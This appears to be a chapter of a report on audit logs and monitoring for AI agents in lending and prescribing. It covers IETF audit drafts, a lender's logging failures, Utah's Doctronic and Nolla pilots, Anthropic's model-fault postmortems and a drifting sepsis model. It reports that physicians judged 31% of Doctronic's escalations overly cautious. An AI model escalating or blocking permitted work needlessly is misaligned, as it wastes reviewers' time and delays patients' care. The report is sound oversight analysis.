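There is a good case for keeping the decision record in OpenTelemetry. It allows custom fields, so the lender can add a case identifier, the policy version and hash, the policy in force, the permission result, the escalation check and the reviewer's verdict. Engineers would maintain one system instead of two, and the record would cover every step, not only those someone thought important in advance. Greptime considers building on the conventions a reasonable bet already, since the core concepts have settled even though names may change. Greptime sells storage for this data, but its argument is sound.

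For the hypothetical lender, this approach would work under four conditions:

- It controls the agent and the tools, so it can add the fields everywhere.
- It turns off sampling for every run that can lead to a decision.
- It keeps the records for the legal period, in storage that the agent's engineers cannot edit.
- It can tolerate finding a lost record the next day.

The last condition is easy to overlook because adding fields does not prevent lost runs. A daily comparison of the loan system with the trace store would detect them. If the loan system has 100 decisions for Tuesday and the trace store has only 98 complete runs, staff can find the missing two while the source documents and the applicants' files are still available. A daily comparison is probably good enough when the decision is to request another document.

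This approach is not enough when the agent pays out a loan or issues a prescription. Those actions need the fail-closed logging described earlier, plus ordinary tracing for debugging. The approach also fails if the lender rents a complete agent whose supplier will not add the fields or pass on the identifiers.

The complaint that ready-made tools are immature was largely right in 2024, when the conventions did not cover agents or tools, but by late 2026 it is only partly right. A lender with capable engineers can fill in most of the missing fields in a modest project, but one that installs a product with its default settings will still be unable to explain case A-2071.

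### Draft internet standards for audit records

Several proposals to standardise the missing fields are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so its presence on the IETF's website doesn't mean the organisation supports it. A draft expires after about six months unless the author renews it.

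*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for hash-chained records, with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. The first version appeared in March and the second in August. Shaw reports that the draft requires a record before any high-risk or denied action, and that its latest version adds signed statements that a set of records is complete. The rule on denied actions would require a record of the refused request in A-2071.

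*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on cases where one agent acts for another. It proposes passing audit information with each request, so that an auditor can link the user's intent, each agent's authority and the action that followed. This would help if the lender's agent hands the identity check to another company's agent. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's messages so that others can verify them.

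*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to what a regulated firm needs. It describes a package of evidence for outside inspection. A companion draft covers escalation to a person, which the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out. The May version was due to expire on 24 November 2026.

The drafts differ on what to do when logging fails. Some require a durable record before an action may proceed, while another recommends that software that only observes an agent let the agent continue. Both rules can be right, since the first suits loan decision records and the second suits debugging traces. Another draft accepts a limit that hash chains also have, since checking the records cannot reveal an action that was never recorded.

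According to Shaw, the IETF effort on agent auditing had held an exploratory session but was not yet a formal working group. A final standard is therefore unlikely to arrive before the lender needs its log. Following one of these drafts also would not give the lender the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised European standard can provide. The lender is better off defining its own fields now, with a written description of each, and translating them into a standard format later, because it can't recover details, such as the policy version, that nobody recorded at the time.

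## Case reports from regulated deployments and a model provider

Guda and colleagues describe a US lender whose agents check new customers for a consumer credit product. The lender discovered gaps in its logs after launch, when an internal audit found failures that the monitoring had missed.

### Customer checks at a US lender

The lender's older process, which the agents replaced, took a median of two to three days per case. Its reviewers worked in several systems and wrote free-form notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for some refusals but not others.

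A coordinating agent now calls four others in a fixed order. They verify identity documents, fetch the credit bureau report, work out which bank-payment rules apply, and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinator then passes, refers or rejects the case and records the reasons. About four in five cases finish the same day, and staff complete the rest within a week.

That is a large improvement for most applicants. It is less clear that the harder cases got faster, because the old figure is a median for all cases and the new one is an upper limit for referred cases only. Staff numbers used to limit how many cases could be processed, but the rate limits and prices of outside checking services now limit the automated ones. If one case in five still goes to a person, though, doubling the applications also doubles the number sent to reviewers.

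Fixing the missing case identifiers described earlier took a lot of work, because engineers had to change every tool's interface and then test and validate the tool again. After the fix, internal audit could rebuild the chain of tool calls for any case.

Access reviews also found that the agents ran under service accounts with far more access than any single task needed, because the lender's access system could not limit an account to one agent's job. Nobody had abused the access. But a count of blocked attempts would have looked excellent during this period, because the permission checks refused almost nothing.

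### Why a complete log would have passed the outdated policy

The worst failure occurred after the compliance team removed the extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new policy, but the person who had to sign it off had not yet done so, and the agent kept applying the old one. Customers had to complete a step that the lender no longer required, which raised a possible problem under consumer protection law.

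As with the variant of case A-2071 discussed earlier, the reconstruction gate would have passed these cases because the policy store still listed the old policy as approved and in effect. The log would have been complete and accurate, and would have named the outdated policy version.

A drift alert would have missed the failure too, because the agent's behaviour did not change. Suppose the agent normally asked 25 of 100 applicants a day for extra verification, and ten of those were above the new cut-off. From the day the policy changed, it should have asked only 15, but it kept asking 25, so the chart stayed flat. Once someone signed off the new policy, the count would have dropped to 15, and a cumulative sum chart would probably have raised an alarm a few days after the fault had ended.

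Three other alerts could have worked:

- **An overdue sign-off.** The lender gets an alert if a delivered policy is still unapproved on the date it should take effect. This needs no cases at all.
- **A version mismatch.** The comparison with the compliance team's register, recommended earlier, flags the first affected case.
- **A missing change.** Whoever updates a policy writes down what should happen next, here that extra checks above the cut-off fall to zero. Ten such checks on the first day would show that the update had not taken effect.

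Guda and colleagues would send affected cases to a person until someone approves the new version. If "affected" means every case that uses the policy, reviewers would receive 100 cases a day instead of 20. The lender could instead apply both versions and escalate only the cases where they disagree, which is ten a day in this example.

### Applicants who never had a run

The product's two-factor authentication required both an active mobile number and an active email address. Roughly one applicant in nine had only one of these, usually because they had lost access to an old email account. The lender considered a separate route for them but dropped it because it was too expensive for the product.

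These people never entered the pipeline, so there was no run, trace or decision log for them. The following figures are per 900 applicants.

| Outcome | Applicants | Share of runs | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the same day | 640 | 80% | 71% |
| Referred to staff | 160 | 20% | 18% |
| Stopped before the first step | 100 | Not counted | 11% |

A dashboard built on runs would show the 80% but not the 100 people. The agent could improve every month while more applicants dropped out before reaching it. To count those applicants, the lender has to track how many people reach each stage of the application, starting from the form's first screen, and split the counts by age group or region where it lawfully holds that data. It is unsettled whether a lender has any obligation to these applicants. Guda and colleagues note that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the test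 for discriminatory effects, but similar state laws still apply.

### What a self-reported account can prove

The lender is unnamed and its records are confidential. The researchers have published a working version of their controls, but it runs on synthetic data and produced none of the results above. Outsiders cannot check the four-in-five figure, and the account does not say how many customers faced the unnecessary step or how long the old policy stayed in use.

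The account also contradicts itself about the sign-off requirement. According to one passage, the requirement caused the delay that kept the old policy in use. According to another, the lender introduced it after that failure as the remedy. The first version would support speeding up approvals, while the second would support adding them.

An account like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If it describes the mechanism, other firms can test for the same failure. The admissions are more credible than the successes, because the people who built the system had little reason to invent a failure that their own monitoring missed. The before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the agents, because it had no control group and the lender tidied its rules and records at the same time.

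### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah publishes much more about its trials. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a field can agree to temporarily relax a state rule for one company. Utah's first prescribing pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot went live in January 2026, according to TechTarget.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's pilot. A newer pilot lets Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the newer pilot's three stages of review.

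| Physician's role | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Doctronic's system must refer a case to a physician if the information conflicts, if a pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient asks. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a physician. Each month the company must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US credit law has requirements this specific.

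The agreement is vaguer about records. The company promises to log "every decision point" and make the log available for review, but the agreement specifies no log fields or retention period. It also exempts the AI from the part of Utah's telehealth law that requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. As a result, the state may be able to inspect how the system made a renewal decision more easily than the patient can.

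### Disagreement and escalation rates

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

In every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations, of which a physician questioned about 65, and 280 escalations, of which about 87 were needless. A reader could not work out the 65 or the 87 from the 28% escalation rate alone. This is the most useful published example of the two measures the hypothetical lender needs alongside its escalation rate, because physicians reviewed the automated decisions as well as the escalated ones.

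The results also show that 97% of recommendations were found appropriate by at least one physician. As described, a second physician reviewed a case only when the first asked for more information, so the second review could remove objections but never add any. The 91% is the better estimate of first-time agreement. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the approved cases to a second physician.

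The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. The sample was small. If it had covered 250 requests, with 180 recommendations, the margin of error on the 91% would be about four percentage points.

Doctronic's proposal had cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That study involved a different task, but the gap between 99.2% and 91% is a good reason to measure agreement again in the setting where the system will be used.

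The published agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. A sister renewal pilot requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, then over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short. With only 250 requests, though, even a numerical pass mark is imprecise. The 98% mark allows up to four disagreements, so a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine.

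In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state says that companies treat escalation as the tool working correctly and gain nothing by escalating less. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more, given how many escalations were overcautious. Both positions are reasonable, but the company does have a reason to reduce escalations, because they take up physicians' time. Suppose tuning removes 60 of the 87 needless escalations per 1,000 requests and ten of the 193 justified ones. The escalation rate falls from 28% to 21%, which looks like an improvement, but ten more patients receive a renewal that a physician would have stopped to check.

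The state has usefully tightened one rule. Originally, the whole pilot could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, plus the state's approval, to leave it. The list includes allergy tablets and blood thinners, and 250 pooled prescriptions might have included only a handful for blood thinners.

After about three months, the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with the physicians as carrying no, minor, or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside test had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

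The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called for an immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the objection. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the two sides later set up a joint working group. The board's objection identified no faulty prescription, but it led to more outside scrutiny.

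### What 100 or 500 clean cases establish

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026 and runs for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which allows state-approved auditors to receive de-identified data on individual patients. Utah does not appear to have published results by early December, but the best result that the review stages could produce can still be calculated.

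If the true error rate is $p$ and cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Cases reviewed without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
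| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So when physicians stop approving Nolla's prescriptions in advance, a perfect record would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that upper bound would be 0.6%, and a single error would raise it to just under 1%. These rates may be tolerable for acne creams, which are all that Nolla's AI can prescribe, but they would be much harder to accept for blood thinners.

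The bounds also assume that the reviewing physician notices every error. If physicians catch only half, 500 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%. The bounds also require all the cases to come from the same system. If Nolla changed its model after the 300th patient, only the last 200 would count towards the new one, and the bound would be 1.5%.

The weekly sample is there to detect later changes, and its size affects how quickly it does so. If it contains 20 cases and the error rate rises to 2%, the sample would contain no errors in about two weeks out of three. Five weeks of samples would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

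### Faults at a model provider

A deployer can also receive a worse model through no fault of its own. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes faults that had intermittently degraded its Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, covers problems with the company's coding agent and related products, which did not affect the API.

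| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September |
| A server setting corrupted some output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| A compiler fault disturbed the choice of tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |
| The default reasoning effort was lower | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
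| An instruction to be brief reduced quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A change to load balancing then made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to that model. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, which for an agent would concentrate the damage in a few runs.

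Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final scores barely moved. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. In 2026, the change to the brevity instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but a wider set of tests later found a drop of about 3% on one evaluation. In both years, user complaints started the investigation.

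Could the hypothetical lender have noticed any of this? Its decision log would not have helped much, because the model's name and version did not change. Some simple checks would have done better:

- The corrupted output sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. A program that looks for unexpected alphabets in a decision or letter would have caught those cases the same day.
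- The bug that deleted earlier reasoning also made the software reuse less of its stored input. A firm that logs cached tokens for each call could have seen that figure fall.
- A record of the reasoning setting and the product version with every run would have dated the March and April changes.

The routing fault was harder to detect. If the lender had replayed 200 fixed cases with one model call each, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have affected one or two calls, and those might still have given the right answer. At 16%, it would have affected 32. If a quarter of those had changed the result, eight cases would have come out differently, enough to stand out if normally only two or three do. Through Amazon's cloud service, where the fault peaked at 0.18% of requests, the lender would almost certainly have seen no effect.

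### A hospital alert that drifted

An older case from health care shows an easily visible drift, though in a single prediction model rather than an agent. Many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

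*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis model in April 2020. The software had not changed, but the model was flagging feverish patients with a virus as possible sepsis cases. Any of the charts described earlier would have detected a shift this large within days, but staff hardly needed one because they were receiving the alerts.

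### How each failure came to light

| Failure | What revealed it | Why routine monitoring could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lender: logs not tied to cases | Internal audit | Every call was logged and succeeded |
| Lender: excessive permissions | Access review | The system refused almost nothing |
| Lender: outdated policy | Internal audit | The agent's behaviour stayed the same |
| Lender: one applicant in nine excluded | Observation of the applicant population | There was no run to measure |
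| Doctronic: needless escalations | Physicians who reviewed every case | The escalation rate does not separate needless from justified |
| Anthropic: faults in 2025 and 2026 | Users' complaints | Tests were too noisy or too narrow |
| Sepsis model: false alerts | Staff who received the alerts | It could not; the alert rate more than doubled |

In most of these cases, somebody found the problem by comparing the system with a source outside its own records, such as the compliance team's policy, the full list of applicants or a physician's judgement. Only the sepsis model's problem showed up in its own output rate. This pattern is probably overrepresented in case reports, because faults that an alert catches within an hour are rarely published.

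Complaints worked for Anthropic because it has a very large user base, and many of those users use the product all day and notice when it gets worse. A credit applicant usually applies once and has nothing to compare it with. The applicants the lender over-verified had no way to know the rule had changed.

A lender's closest substitute is a regular audit that starts from outside the log. Each month, an auditor could pick 20 applications at random from the intake system, including abandoned ones, and work out the right result from the compliance team's current policy before opening the agent's record. A sample of that size has an 88% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of applications, but only a 15% chance of including one that affects 0.8%, as the routing fault did in its first weeks.
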